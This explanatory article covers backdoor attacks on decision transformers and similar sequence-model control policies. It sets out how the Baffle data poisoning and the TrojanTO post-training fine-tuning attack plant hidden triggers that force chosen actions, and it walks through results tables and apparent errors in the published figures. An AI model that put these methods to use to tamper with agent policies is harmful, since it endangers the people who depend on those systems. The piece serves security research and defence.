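# Backdoor attacks on decision transformers and other return-conditioned sequence-model policies

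## What is a decision transformer, and what counts as a backdoor in one?

A decision transformer is a neural network that controls an agent, such as a simulated robot or a game player, by predicting its next action much as a language model predicts the next word. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the design to train agents from recorded experience alone. The input includes the agent's recent history and a number that sets how much reward the user wants from the rest of the episode. A backdoor attack plants a hidden rule in the model, which behaves normally until its input contains a pattern the attacker chose, called the trigger. The model then acts as the attacker decided in advance.

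Security researchers have studied backdoors in other reinforcement-learning agents since at least 2019, and began studying them in decision transformers later. Most of the experiments that directly concern decision transformers come from *TrojanTO* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026.

### Learning from recordings

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state $s_t$ at each timestep $t$ (for a robot, perhaps its joint angles and velocities), takes an action $a_t$, and receives a numerical reward $r_t$. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and training tries to maximize the return, which is the sum of rewards over an episode. Agents usually gather their own experience by trial and error. In offline reinforcement learning, the developer must instead train a good policy from a fixed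 dataset of recorded trajectories, often produced by mediocre policies, with no further interaction with the environment.

The simplest thing to do with such a dataset is to copy it. Behaviour cloning trains a network to output whatever action the recording shows in a given state, and so it copies the bad episodes as faithfully as the good ones. The decision transformer adds a label to each timestep that tells good episodes from bad. The label is the return-to-go, the sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the episode:

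$$\hat{R}_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} r_{t'}$$

Once a network has learned which actions came before high returns and which came before low ones, it can take a high return as input and choose actions like those that led to high returns. *Decision ConvFormer* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2023) classes the method as return-conditioned behaviour cloning, which is a fair description.

### Tokens, context window and loss

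Chen and colleagues rewrite each trajectory as one long sequence with three entries, or tokens, per timestep:

$$(\hat{R}_1, s_1, a_1, \hat{R}_2, s_2, a_2, \ldots, \hat{R}_T, s_T, a_T)$$

The return-to-go and the state come before the action in the sequence, so the predicted action can depend on both. A small learned layer converts each token into a vector of a common length, and the model adds another vector that marks the timestep. The transformer then passes the sequence through attention layers, in which each position takes a weighted mixture of the tokens in the sequence. A causal mask sets the weights of all later tokens to zero, so the output at the position of $s_t$ depends only on tokens up to and including $s_t$. The model predicts $a_t$ from that output.

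The input covers only the last $K$ timesteps of the episode, called the context window. Chen and colleagues set $K$ to 20 for their simulated walking and running tasks. When the model acts, the window holds $3K-1$ tokens rather than $3K$, because the model has not yet chosen the current action.

Training is ordinary supervised learning. The developer samples segments of $K$ timesteps from the dataset and adjusts the network to reduce the gap between the predicted action $\hat{a}_t$ and the recorded one. For actions that are real-valued vectors, such as motor torques, the loss on a segment is the mean squared error

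$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=1}^{K} \lVert \hat{a}_t - a_t \rVert^2$$

and for a finite menu of actions, such as the buttons of a game controller, cross-entropy takes its place. No term in this loss rewards a good action or penalises a poor one. Rewards enter the model only through the return-to-go tokens in its input.

### The return update at run time

In a recording, anyone can compute the return-to-go by adding up the rewards that followed. A running agent has no such record of the future. The user supplies a target return as the first token, and after each step the software subtracts the reward that the agent has just received:

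$$\hat{R}_{t+1} = \hat{R}_t - r_t$$

Take an episode of three steps with rewards 1, 0 and 2. Its returns-to-go are $1+0+2=3$, then $0+2=2$, then $2$. If a user asks for a return of 3 and the agent earns the same rewards, the update reproduces the same numbers:

| Step | Input to the model | Output | Reward | Next return-to-go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, $s_1$ | $a_1$ | 1 | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| 2 | 3, $s_1$, $a_1$, 2, $s_2$ | $a_2$ | 0 | 2 − 0 = 2 |
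| 3 | 3, $s_1$, $a_1$, 2, $s_2$, $a_2$, 2, $s_3$ | $a_3$ | 2 | 2 − 2 = 0 |

With a context window of $K=2$, the input at step 3 would shrink to $(2, s_2, a_2, 2, s_3)$, and nothing from step 1 could directly affect the action. If the first action had earned 0 instead of 1, the second return-to-go would have stayed at 3.

The target return steers the agent's behaviour. When Chen and colleagues varied it over a wide range, the agent's returns correlated highly with the requested returns, and the two nearly matched on some tasks, including Pong and the simulated HalfCheetah. An input with that much influence is also a possible place for a trigger. Chen and colleagues warned in the conference version of their paper that reward design by "nefarious actors" could produce unintended behaviour in a model that conditions on desired returns.

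The attack experiments also test two variants of the original decision transformer. *Graph Decision Transformer* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) keeps the same training and run-time procedure but arranges the tokens as a graph whose edges mark which token directly influences which. Decision ConvFormer (Kim and colleagues) replaces attention with learned convolution filters, each mixing only the tokens of the current and previous timesteps. Dai and colleagues call all three "trajectory optimization models", but "sequence model" is the plainer term.

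### What a value-based learner does instead

A value-based offline learner uses the same recordings to estimate long-term value. It fits a function $Q(s,a)$, the return to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, with Bellman updates. In the textbook form, each recorded step moves $Q(s,a)$ towards $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, which is the reward received plus the estimated value of the best action in the next state $s'$, multiplied by a discount factor $\gamma$. The policy then prefers the actions with the highest estimates. Because each estimate depends on another, errors spread, especially for actions that the dataset never shows. Algorithms of this family therefore either keep the policy close to the recorded actions or deliberately lower doubtful values, as Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) does. TD3+BC and IQL are two other common members. The advantage of these learners is stitching,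 the ability to join the good half of one trajectory to the good half of another. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats decision transformers' weakness at stitching as their central limitation. Because a value-based learner's training target includes the reward, changing a recorded reward changes which actions the learner prefers, and many earlier backdoor attacks relied on this.

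### Backdoor, trigger and target action

Dai and colleagues give the attacker's aim a precise form. Let $\pi$ be the clean policy, $\tilde{\pi}$ the altered one, $\delta$ the trigger and $a^\dagger$ the target action, meaning the action that the attacker wants. The attacker looks for a $\tilde{\pi}$ that makes the following sum small:

$$\sum_{s} \lVert \tilde{\pi}([a],[s]+\delta,[\hat{R}])_t - a^\dagger \rVert + \lambda \lVert \tilde{\pi}([a],[s],[\hat{R}])_t - \pi([a],[s],[\hat{R}])_t \rVert$$

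The square brackets stand for the past actions, states and returns-to-go in the context window. The trigger is a fixed offset that the attacker adds only to the most recent state. The left-hand term shrinks as the output on triggered input gets closer to the target action. The right-hand term shrinks as the altered policy matches the clean one more closely on ordinary input, which hides the backdoor. The weight $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much this concealment counts.

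An attacker who plants a backdoor changes the model beforehand so that a known disturbance of its input produces a known action, whereas one who uses an adversarial perturbation leaves the model alone and searches for a disturbance that happens to disrupt its behavior. A backdoor is useful even to an attacker who can already tamper with the agent's observations, because tampering may well degrade a clean model, but using it to dictate an exact movement is much harder.

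Dai and colleagues study action-level backdoors, in which the trigger forces one specified action. In a policy-level backdoor, the attacker wants a certain long-run outcome, most often a low return, and does not care which actions produce it. Dai and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car. With a policy-level backdoor, an attacker could redirect the car from a school to a hospital by any route. With an action-level backdoor, the attacker could force a sharp turn at a crowded junction, or take the car off its route one triggered turn at a time. They argue that action-level control is the more basic capability, since repeated triggers can add up to a policy-level effect.

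### Where an attacker can act

An attacker can plant a backdoor before, during or after training, and the access required differs at each point.

An attacker who acts before training alters or inserts some of the recorded trajectories in the dataset, then waits for someone else to train on them, without access to the training code or the finished model. The difficulty is making a small share of bad data have an effect that persists through training. Baffle, a 2024 attack on offline learners that Dai and colleagues use as a baseline, works this way and poisons 10% of the trajectories.

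During training, the attacker interferes with the training loop itself, for example by rewriting rewards as they arrive. This set-up is common in research on agents that learn online, and it requires privileged control over the whole training process. Dai and colleagues expect it to become impractical as sequence models grow and training costs rise, but the decision transformers in their own experiments have three layers and were trained on single consumer graphics cards.

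To plant a backdoor after training, the attacker needs write access to the finished weights and a handful of trajectories to tune them with, but not the original dataset. Dai and colleagues describe two scenarios, a tampered policy on a public model-sharing site and an employee who secretly fine-tunes the company's model. Their own attack is of this kind and uses ten trajectories. They express this as a poisoning rate of 0.3% by dividing ten by 3,318, the average number of trajectories in their six datasets. This rate does not measure the same thing as Baffle's 10%, because the attacker alters no dataset. Ten trajectories are also about 1.7% of the smallest dataset and 0.1% of the largest. In principle the attacker could collect the ten by running the model a few times, but in the experiments Dai and colleagues sampled them from the existing datasets.

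Someone still has to activate the backdoor, wherever it was inserted. Dai and colleagues assume that the attacker can change the agent's observations at run time. If states are lists of sensor readings, the attacker would have to interfere with the sensors or with the software that relays their readings. They leave image-based states, where a physical object in view could serve as the trigger, to future work.

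### The simulated tasks

Dai and colleagues ran their experiments on six datasets from D4RL, a collection for offline reinforcement learning that was released as a common benchmark in *D4RL* (Fu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020). All six come from simulations with continuous states and actions. The dataset library *Minari* (2026) still hosts 31 D4RL datasets.

| Task (dataset) | What the agent does | State dimensions | Action dimensions | Trajectories |
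|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (medium-expert) | hops forward on one leg | 11 | 3 | 3,213 |
| HalfCheetah (medium) | runs on two legs | 17 | 6 | 1,000 |
| Walker2d (medium) | walks on two legs | 17 | 6 | 1,190 |
| AntMaze (umaze) | steers a four-legged body through a U-shaped maze | 27 | 8 | 10,153 |
| Kitchen (partial) | moves an arm to open a microwave, turn on a burner and so on | 59 | 9 | 600 |
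| Pen (cloned) | turns a pen in a simulated human hand | 45 | 24 | 3,754 |

"Medium" data come from a partly trained agent, and "medium-expert" data mix that agent's episodes with an expert's. AntMaze gives very sparse rewards, while the three locomotion tasks reward progress throughout each episode.

### Scoring an attack

Dai and colleagues use three measures. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered trials that hit the target. In each of $N_e = 100$ evaluation episodes they apply the trigger at a single step $i_k$ and compare the output action $\tilde{a}^{(k)}$ with the target, component by component:

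$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N_e}\sum_{k=1}^{N_e} \mathbf{1}\left(|\tilde{a}^{(k)}_j - a^\dagger_j| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every component } j\right)$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when every component falls within the tolerance $\varepsilon$ and 0 otherwise. Benign task performance (BTP) divides the return $B_k$ that the backdoored policy earns in episode $k$, without the trigger, by the clean policy's return $C_k$, and averages the ratios:

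$$\text{BTP} = \frac{1}{N_e}\left(\frac{B_1}{C_1} + \frac{B_2}{C_2} + \cdots + \frac{B_{N_e}}{C_{N_e}}\right)$$

Combined performance (CP) is their harmonic mean:

$$\text{CP} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{ASR} \cdot \text{BTP}}{\text{ASR} + \text{BTP}}$$

Suppose the target action on Hopper is (1, 1, 1) and the tolerance is 0.05. An output of (0.98, 1.00, 0.70) fails because its third component is off by 0.30, even though the other two are within tolerance. If 80 of 100 episodes pass, ASR is 0.80. If the clean policy averages a return of 3,000 per episode and the backdoored one averages 2,700, BTP is 0.90, and CP is 1.44 / 1.70, or about 0.85.

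The all-components rule makes a high ASR harder to reach on tasks with many action dimensions. If each component independently had a 90% chance of landing within tolerance, the ASR would be 0.73 for Hopper's three components and 0.08 for Pen's 24. Dai and colleagues say that they cap BTP at 1 so that accidental improvements don't count, but a few entries in their full results exceed 1, with one reaching 1.199.

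They also compute CP separately for each run and then average, which can make a row of results look like a misprint. For Baffle against the decision transformer on Walker2d, they report an average ASR of 0.328, an average BTP of 0.581 and a CP of 0.000, although the harmonic mean of the two averages would be about 0.42. The averages cover three target actions. For one, the attack nearly always succeeded but the policy's ordinary return fell to zero. For the other two, the policy kept most of its return but the attack never succeeded. The CP of zero is correct because no single backdoored model both worked and stayed hidden.

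None of the three metrics measures harm. ASR covers only one triggered step per episode, and BTP is measured without the trigger. An attack would get the same ASR whether the forced action toppled a walking robot or the next few actions corrected it. Dai and colleagues tested the consequences separately by keeping the trigger active for several steps and recording the return. Without the trigger, the backdoored policy scored 0.866 of the clean return. It scored 0.766 with five triggered steps and 0.018 with ten.

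## Can poisoned training data alone plant a backdoor in a decision transformer?

In the published experiments on sequence models, poisoning the dataset sometimes plants a backdoor, mostly when the attacker's target action is extreme, and on some tasks it hardly works at all. The evidence comes from Baffle, an attack that Gong, Yang and colleagues introduced for other offline learners in *BAFFLE* (2022; IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2024) and that Dai and colleagues then adapted to sequence models.

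### The original recipe

Baffle plants a policy-level backdoor, so the attacker must first find the actions that lower the return most. The low-reward actions in the dataset are poor candidates, because a reasonable policy usually collected the data and even its worst actions may do little damage. Attaching the trigger to a good action and lowering its reward doesn't help much either, because this makes the agent less likely to take that action without pushing it towards a harmful one.

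Gong and colleagues get their bad actions from a deliberately weak agent. They train it on the same dataset with an ordinary offline learning algorithm, changed to minimize the return instead of maximizing it. This needs no access to the simulator. On HalfCheetah the weakest agent scored −374, against 4,706 for the best clean agent, and on Hopper it scored 252 against 3,559. They argue that this method especially suits offline data, because an agent that learned to fail by trial and error would fall over at once and never see most states, whereas a recorded dataset already covers many of them.

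The attacker then picks 10% of the timesteps at random and rewrites each one:

$$\langle s,\ a,\ r \rangle \;\rightarrow\; \langle s+\delta,\ a_w,\ r_h \rangle$$

Here $a_w$ is the weak agent's action in state $s$, and $r_h$ is a reward higher than 75% of those in the dataset. In the three robot tasks, the trigger $\delta$ sets three velocities of one body part in the state to their median values in the dataset. In a driving task with camera images, the trigger is a small white patch in a corner. The poison is inconspicuous because neither the reward nor any single trigger value is unusual. The rewritten steps replace the originals, so the dataset also stays the same size. In the Hopper dataset, the attacker rewrites about 200,000 of the two million steps.

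Gong and colleagues tested nine offline learners, none of them a sequence model. Showing the trigger for 20 consecutive steps cut the average return by 47% to 65%, depending on the task, while poisoning lowered the return without the trigger by 3.4%. One of the nine learners, behaviour cloning, never uses rewards, so at least in that case the altered states and actions were enough to plant the backdoor.

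### From bad returns to one fixed action

Dai and colleagues turned Baffle into an action-level attack by dropping the weak agent and writing the same target action into every poisoned step. The original poisons 10% of single timesteps, but the adapted version poisons 10% of whole trajectories (100 of 1,000 on HalfCheetah), adding the trigger to their states and setting their rewards to a fixed value.

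The altered rewards reach a decision transformer only through the returns-to-go. Consider again an episode with rewards 1, 0 and 2, whose returns-to-go are 3, 2 and 2. If the attacker raises the second reward to 2, the returns-to-go become 5, 4 and 2. The poisoned action at step 2 now follows a higher return-to-go, so the model learns to associate it with better episodes. On HalfCheetah, the adapted attack didn't inflate the rewards, because its fixed value is lower than the roughly 5 per step that a clean decision transformer earns there. This probably matters little, because neither ASR nor BTP changed much when Dai and colleagues varied the reward attached to the target action in a test with a version of their own attack.

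Poisoning whole trajectories probably matters more, because of the context window. Inside a poisoned trajectory, the window contains triggered states and copies of the target action, with no normal behaviour, so a model can predict the next action by repeating the previous one, without using the trigger. At test time, only the latest state carries the trigger and the earlier actions are ordinary, so repeating the previous action produces ordinary behaviour and the backdoor stays inactive.

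This shortcut is an inference, but Dai and colleagues give a closely related warning that the contexts around a trigger in training may differ from those in which the attacker activates it. The average attack success rate of their own post-training attack also fell from 0.719 to 0.528 when they put the trigger on every state of a poisoned segment instead of just one.

The original Baffle would give the model less chance to take this shortcut. With 10% of single steps poisoned at random, a window of 20 steps contains two poisoned steps on average. About 13% of the time ($0.9^{19}$), the 19 steps before a poisoned one are all clean, as they are at test time. Dai and colleagues do not report testing this single-step version on sequence models, so their comparison may understate what data poisoning can do.

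The adapted version is also much easier to spot in the dataset than the original. One trajectory in ten would repeat the same action from beginning to end, and simply counting repeated actions would reveal this. BTP doesn't capture this weakness because it measures only how well the trained policy hides the backdoor.

### Results on three architectures

Averaged over three architectures, six tasks and three target actions, the adapted Baffle reached a CP of 0.342. The averages by task vary a great deal:

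| Task | Decision transformer | Graph Decision Transformer | Decision ConvFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.313 | 0.360 | 0.578 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.075 | 0.242 | 0.237 |
| Walker2d | 0.000 | 0.255 | 0.252 |
| AntMaze | 0.208 | 0.318 | 0.266 |
| Kitchen | 0.766 | 0.329 | 0.557 |
| Pen | 0.515 | 0.347 | 0.542 |
| Average | 0.313 | 0.309 | 0.405 |

The attack's clearest success against the original decision transformer was on Kitchen, where it hit the target in 94.6% of triggered trials. Its CP stayed between 0.746 and 0.788 whichever target action the attacker chose, and it beat the post-training attack of Dai and colleagues, which scored 0.614 on the same task and model. Kitchen has the smallest dataset, so only 60 trajectories were poisoned. Dai and colleagues do not explain why Kitchen was so easy to attack.

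Training on poisoned data left no measurable backdoor in Graph Decision Transformer on HalfCheetah and Walker2d with either of two target actions inside the range of possible movements. The poisoned model earned its full ordinary return and did not produce the target action in any triggered trial.

Much of the variation comes from the target action. Dai and colleagues used three targets. All-ones sets every component of the action to 1, the upper limit. "Arithmetic" counts up in tenths (0.0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on), and "fixed random" is one irregular vector reused throughout. Baffle's average CP was 0.745 for all-ones, 0.123 for "arithmetic" and 0.159 for "fixed random". If they had tested only all-ones, as they say earlier studies commonly did, data poisoning would have looked more than twice as effective.

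The average for the "arithmetic" target may include some impossible tests. If the target keeps rising by 0.1 per component across Pen's 24 action components, the last one is 2.3, which a policy with outputs bounded at 1 could never reach. Every attack tested scored an ASR of zero on Pen with this target, on all three architectures. Leaving Pen out would raise Baffle's average only to about 0.15, so the conclusion about Baffle doesn't change.

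Dai and colleagues also measured the damage from repeated triggers. Without the trigger, a policy poisoned by Baffle earned 0.751 of the clean return. With the trigger active for five, ten and twenty consecutive steps, it earned 0.514, 0.558 and 0.484. The poison reduced the return, but longer triggers did not steadily increase the damage.

### Does more poison help?

An obvious response to a weak attack is to poison more of the data. Dai and colleagues tested this on three tasks, raising the share of poisoned trajectories from 10% to 90%. The 10% figures match those for the decision transformer with the all-ones target, the easiest of their three targets for Baffle. Each cell gives ASR, then BTP:

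| Task | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.623 / 0.986 | 0.907 / 0.955 | 0.960 / 0.972 | 0.967 / 0.890 | 1.000 / 0.848 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.093 / 0.930 | 0.203 / 0.938 | 0.227 / 0.945 | 0.300 / 0.925 | 0.177 / 0.892 |
| Walker2d | 0.000 / 0.983 | 0.017 / 0.970 | 0.030 / 0.933 | 0.267 / 0.542 | 1.000 / 0.064 |

On Hopper, poisoning 30% of the trajectories planted a backdoor that worked nine times in ten and reduced the ordinary return by less than 5%. At 50%, the CP reached 0.965, slightly above the post-training attack's 0.926 in the same comparison. Hopper is easier partly because its actions have fewer components, but HalfCheetah and Walker2d have the same number as each other and still behaved quite differently.

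On HalfCheetah, the attack worked poorly at every poisoning rate, with an attack success rate (ASR) that peaked at 0.300 when 70% of trajectories were poisoned, then fell. On Walker2d, the attack had almost no success until 70% of trajectories were poisoned, and by then the policy had lost nearly half its return. At 90%, the attack hit the target every time, but the policy was useless without the trigger, so any developer who tested it would reject it. It presumably performed so badly because it had only 119 clean trajectories to learn from.

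Poisoning rates of 30% and above are also hard to achieve in practice. On Hopper, 30% would require 964 trajectories that each repeat one action throughout. Someone who could publish such a dataset without anyone looking at it might well be able to publish a finished model instead.

### Why the target action matters

Dai and colleagues ran a separate comparison of six target actions. Besides the three above, it includes all zeros, all minus ones and a pattern that alternates between 0.5 and −0.5. The figures are ASR:

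| Target action | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ones | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| All minus ones | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| All zeros | 0.513 | 0.777 | 0.110 |
| "Arithmetic" | 0.513 | 0.507 | 0.413 |
| "Fixed random" | 0.413 | 0.420 | 0.243 |
| Alternating ±0.5 | 0.435 | 0.160 | 0.253 |

Attacks targeting extreme actions succeeded almost every time, while most of those targeting interior actions succeeded less than half the time. Results can be compared only within a column, because Dai and colleagues used Baffle for HalfCheetah and Walker2d but their own post-training attack for Hopper. The Hopper column shows the same pattern, which suggests that extreme targets are easier for both kinds of attack.

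Part of the reason may lie in the squared-error loss. The following illustration is not an experiment from the paper. Suppose the trigger barely changes the state, so that the network gives nearly the same output with and without it. The poisoned examples then pull this output towards the target action $a^\dagger$, and the clean examples pull it towards the recorded action $a$. If the target has weight $w$ and the clean action has weight $1-w$, the network minimizes

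$$w\,(x-a^\dagger)^2 + (1-w)\,(x-a)^2$$

and the minimum lies at the blend $x = w\,a^\dagger + (1-w)\,a$. This blend is within the tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the target only if

$$w \ge 1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{|a - a^\dagger|}$$

If an action component has a clean value of 0.8 and the tolerance is 0.1, the blend must reach at least 0.9 for a target of 1, which requires $w = 0.5$. For a target of 0, it must fall to 0.1, which requires $w = 0.875$. An attack that moves the output 70% of the way to the target would succeed in the first case, with an output of 0.94, and fail in the second, with an output of 0.24.

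The attack would be easier if the actions were discrete. Cross-entropy training would give the target action a probability of about $w$, so any $w$ above about one half would make it the most likely choice, no matter which action the attacker targets. This fits the view of Dai and colleagues that continuous actions are harder to control precisely than discrete ones.

Blending can't fully explain these results. By the same formula, a target of −1 is even further from 0.8 and needs a weight of about 0.944, yet the all-minus-ones target succeeded in every triggered trial. If clean actions swing between high and low values, as they often do when a robot runs, the all-ones target should also be difficult, because some component of the clean action will usually be low.

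Saturation of the output layer could explain the remaining difference. Many control policies pass their raw output through a function such as the hyperbolic tangent, which flattens out near −1 and 1. Any raw output above about 1.47 ends up within 0.1 of the upper limit, so the poisoned examples need only push it high enough. To end up within 0.1 of zero, the raw output must lie between about −0.1 and 0.1. Clipping actions to the allowed range would have a similar effect, because an overshoot would still count as a hit. Both explanations are hypotheses that could be checked against the code of the three models, and comparing ASR with and without the bounded output would test them directly.

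### Two results that disagree

The preprint of *TrojanTO* contains two sets of figures for Baffle against the decision transformer with the all-ones target, at 10% poisoning. One belongs to the dose experiment and the other to the full results by target action. They show the same pairs of numbers with ASR and BTP exchanged:

| Task | Dose experiment (ASR / BTP) | Results by target action (ASR / BTP) | CP in both |
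|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.623 / 0.986 | 0.986 / 0.623 | 0.743 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.093 / 0.930 | 0.930 / 0.093 | 0.166 |
| Walker2d | 0.000 / 0.983 | 0.983 / 0.000 | 0.000 |

The two versions report opposite failures on Walker2d. In the results by target action, the backdoor works but the policy is ruined, whereas in the dose experiment the policy is intact but the backdoor does not work.

The dose experiment is more likely to have the labels right. Its figures change fairly smoothly as the poisoning rate rises. Swapping its labels would mean that a Walker2d policy trained on 90% poisoned data kept its full ordinary return while its backdoor almost never worked, which is implausible. The decision transformers poisoned with the other two target actions also kept between 86% and 97% of their return on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, so a return of zero from the same share of poisoned data would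 be odd.

The absolute ASRs in the comparison of six target actions are a poor guide to which labels are correct. Baffle scored 1.000 on HalfCheetah and 0.993 on Walker2d there, which seems to support the other reading, but the comparison used a different set of trigger dimensions. Its ASR was also far higher than in the full results for targets that the label exchange doesn't affect. For the "arithmetic" target on HalfCheetah, it was 0.507, against 0.020 in the full results for the decision transformer.

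CP is a harmonic mean, so swapping ASR and BTP doesn't change it. The overall average of 0.342 and the large gap between all-ones and the interior targets are therefore the same whichever version is right, but the separate averages for ASR and BTP differ. If the dose experiment is correct, Baffle's average ASR against the decision transformer falls from 0.430 to about 0.31 and its BTP rises from 0.719 to about 0.84. The decision transformer would then no longer have the highest ASR of the three architectures, and the attack would usually fail because the backdoor never formed, rather than because it ruined the policy.

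A second problem does affect CP. For Decision ConvFormer with the all-ones target, the full results list the same figures on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d for Baffle and for Input Model Co-optimization (IMC), an attack that adjusts the trigger and the model together. The figures match to three decimal places, which is unlikely to be a coincidence, so at least one attack probably has the wrong figures. If Baffle's true CP in these three cases were anywhere between 0 and 1, its overall average would still be between 0.30 and 0.36, and its all-ones average between 0.62 and 0.79. Dai and colleagues have released their code, so rerunning Baffle on the six affected combinations of model and task would settle both questions, unless the version in the conference proceedings already resolves them.

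## How is a state trigger planted in a sequence model that is already trained?

An attacker who can overwrite a trained model's weights can fine-tune the model on a few trajectories until it outputs the target action whenever the trigger appears, so the backdoor does not have to survive someone else's training run. The attacker can also adjust the trigger during fine-tuning to suit the model. Dai and colleagues' attack, TrojanTO, does both. Averaged over three architectures, six tasks and three target actions, it reached an ASR of 0.719, a BTP of 0.914 and a CP of 0.701, about twice the CP of the adapted Baffle. That average combines many nearly perfect attacks with a smaller number that failed almost completely.

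### The setting

The attack depends on people reusing models that others have trained, as when an organization downloads a tampered policy from a public site. If the organization tested the policy before using it, it would measure only the ordinary return, because the test would not contain the trigger. Dai and colleagues add that collecting data for the tampering would look innocent, because developers routinely run a few episodes after loading a model to check that it works. The attacker could also use the method to add a second backdoor, with a different purpose, to a model that already contains one.

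In the more recent *When the World Lies* (2026), the attacker alters only a pretrained world model, a network that predicts how the environment will change, and the victim then trains a new controller on clean data. The attacker in TrojanTO has an easier task in this respect because they edit the policy that the victim will run.

### Two losses and one poisoned step

The attacker wants the model to output the target action on triggered input and to behave as before on all other input. TrojanTO turns these aims into two losses on the same data.

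The attacker first samples a segment of recorded steps, as in ordinary decision transformer training, and makes a copy of it. One version stays as it was. In the other, the attacker adds the trigger $\delta$ to the state of a single step $t$ and leaves the earlier states, the past actions and the returns-to-go alone. If $B_p$ is the poisoned copy, $a^\dagger$ the target action and $\tilde{\pi}$ the model under attack, the backdoor loss is

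$$\mathcal{L}_p = \mathbb{E}\left[(\tilde{\pi}(B_p)_t - a^\dagger)^2\right]$$

It scores only the action at the triggered step. On the clean copy $B_c$, the model keeps learning to predict the recorded actions:

$$\mathcal{L}_c = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}(\tilde{\pi}(B_c)_t - a_t)^2\right]$$

The attacker then minimizes a weighted sum of the two, $\mathcal{L}_p + \lambda \mathcal{L}_c$. Dai and colleagues call this step batch poisoning.

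Poisoning one step makes the training examples resemble the moment of attack, when only the latest state carries the trigger. Tokens after step $t$ do not affect the output at that step because the causal mask hides them.

Dai and colleagues also compared their two separate losses with a simpler version that applies the ordinary prediction loss to all the data, including the poisoned steps. On the three locomotion tasks, the separate losses raised ASR from 0.474 to 0.667 and lowered BTP slightly, from 0.938 to 0.916. In the simpler version, the one step that carries the trigger competes with all the clean steps around it.

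The attacker's stated objective is for the altered policy to match the original policy on ordinary input, but the clean loss trains it to match the recorded actions. If those actions come from poor episodes, fine-tuning teaches the model to behave poorly even without the trigger, and with only ten trajectories, a few bad ones can do a lot of damage.

### Keeping the long trajectories

The second part of TrojanTO is meant to filter out such bad episodes. It keeps only trajectories longer than a set threshold, on the assumption that longer ones are more likely to show successful behaviour.

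The assumption suits Hopper and Walker2d, where an episode ends when the robot falls over, so a short recording usually means an early fall. Dai and colleagues tested it on these tasks and HalfCheetah by training on the shortest trajectories, on random ones and on the filtered set, with the all-ones target:

| Trajectories used | Hopper (CP) | HalfCheetah (CP) | Walker2d (CP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.130 | 0.970 | 0.401 |
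| Random | 0.344 | 0.969 | 0.943 |
| Filtered | 0.670 | 0.972 | 0.993 |

The choice made no difference on HalfCheetah because its episodes run to a fixed length, so there is nothing to filter.

### Adjusting the trigger and the model in turn

The third part comes from an attack on classifiers. Pang, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *A Tale of Evil Twins*, studied two ways of making a network misclassify something, which are to change the input or to change the model. Changing the input costs fidelity, because the altered input may look wrong to a person. Changing the model costs specificity, because other inputs may suffer. Their method, input model co-optimization (IMC), treats the two as one problem. For an input $x$ and model weights $\theta$, it minimizes

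$$\ell(x;\theta) + u\,\ell_f(x) + v\,\ell_s(\theta)$$

where $\ell$ measures how far the output is from what the attacker wants, $\ell_f$ the loss of fidelity, $\ell_s$ the loss of specificity, and $u$ and $v$ are weights. Since each half of the problem depends on the other, the attacker fixes the model and improves the input, then fixes the input and improves the model, and repeats. Pang and colleagues found that the two changes reinforced each other, so that a combined attack did more than the separate effects would suggest.

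A made-up example with one action component shows why this might help. Suppose that near some state a clean policy outputs $0.3 + 0.5\delta$ and the target is 0.9. With an arbitrary trigger that has no effect on the output, fine-tuning must move the output by 0.6. If the attacker first raises $\delta$ to a permitted limit of 0.8, the output is already 0.7, and fine-tuning must move it by only 0.2. A smaller change to the weights is less likely to disturb ordinary behaviour.

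TrojanTO uses the same alternation. In the trigger phase, it holds the model fixed and moves each component of the trigger by a small fixed step in the direction that lowers the backdoor loss. Each step also takes earlier directions into account, so that one noisy batch does not reverse the update, and TrojanTO clips the trigger to keep it within set bounds. The published formula adds the sign of the gradient instead of subtracting it, which would raise the loss, so this is presumably a notation error. In the model phase, TrojanTO holds the trigger fixed and updates the weights on both losses.

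The alternation stops halfway through the attack. After that only the model changes, which gives it time to learn the final trigger. TrojanTO's only substitute for IMC's fidelity term is the bounds on the trigger, so no term in its objective favors inconspicuous triggers.

### The main comparison

Dai and colleagues ran TrojanTO, IMC and the adapted Baffle on every combination of architecture, task and target action, with three random seeds each, which makes 162 attacked models per method. IMC reached an average ASR of 0.575, a BTP of 0.853 and a CP of 0.551. The table gives CP for TrojanTO, then for IMC:

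| Task | Decision transformer | Graph Decision Transformer | Decision ConvFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.365 / 0.013 | 0.503 / 0.314 | 0.889 / 0.668 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.991 / 0.880 | 0.981 / 0.646 | 1.000 / 0.584 |
| Walker2d | 0.957 / 0.465 | 0.486 / 0.333 | 0.988 / 0.653 |
| AntMaze | 0.302 / 0.133 | 0.336 / 0.188 | 0.559 / 0.752 |
| Kitchen | 0.614 / 0.681 | 0.881 / 0.721 | 0.969 / 0.977 |
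| Pen | 0.664 / 0.667 | 0.653 / 0.590 | 0.477 / 0.655 |
| Average | 0.649 / 0.473 | 0.640 / 0.465 | 0.814 / 0.715 |

TrojanTO scored higher in 13 of the 18 cells. IMC led clearly on AntMaze and Pen with Decision ConvFormer, and by a smaller margin on Kitchen with the decision transformer. Decision ConvFormer was the easiest architecture to attack for both methods.

Three of IMC's Decision ConvFormer results are doubtful because they duplicate Baffle's. Whatever the true CP in those cases, from 0 to 1, IMC's overall average would be between about 0.51 and 0.57, so the error cannot explain TrojanTO's lead of 0.15. It does make the Decision ConvFormer column less reliable.

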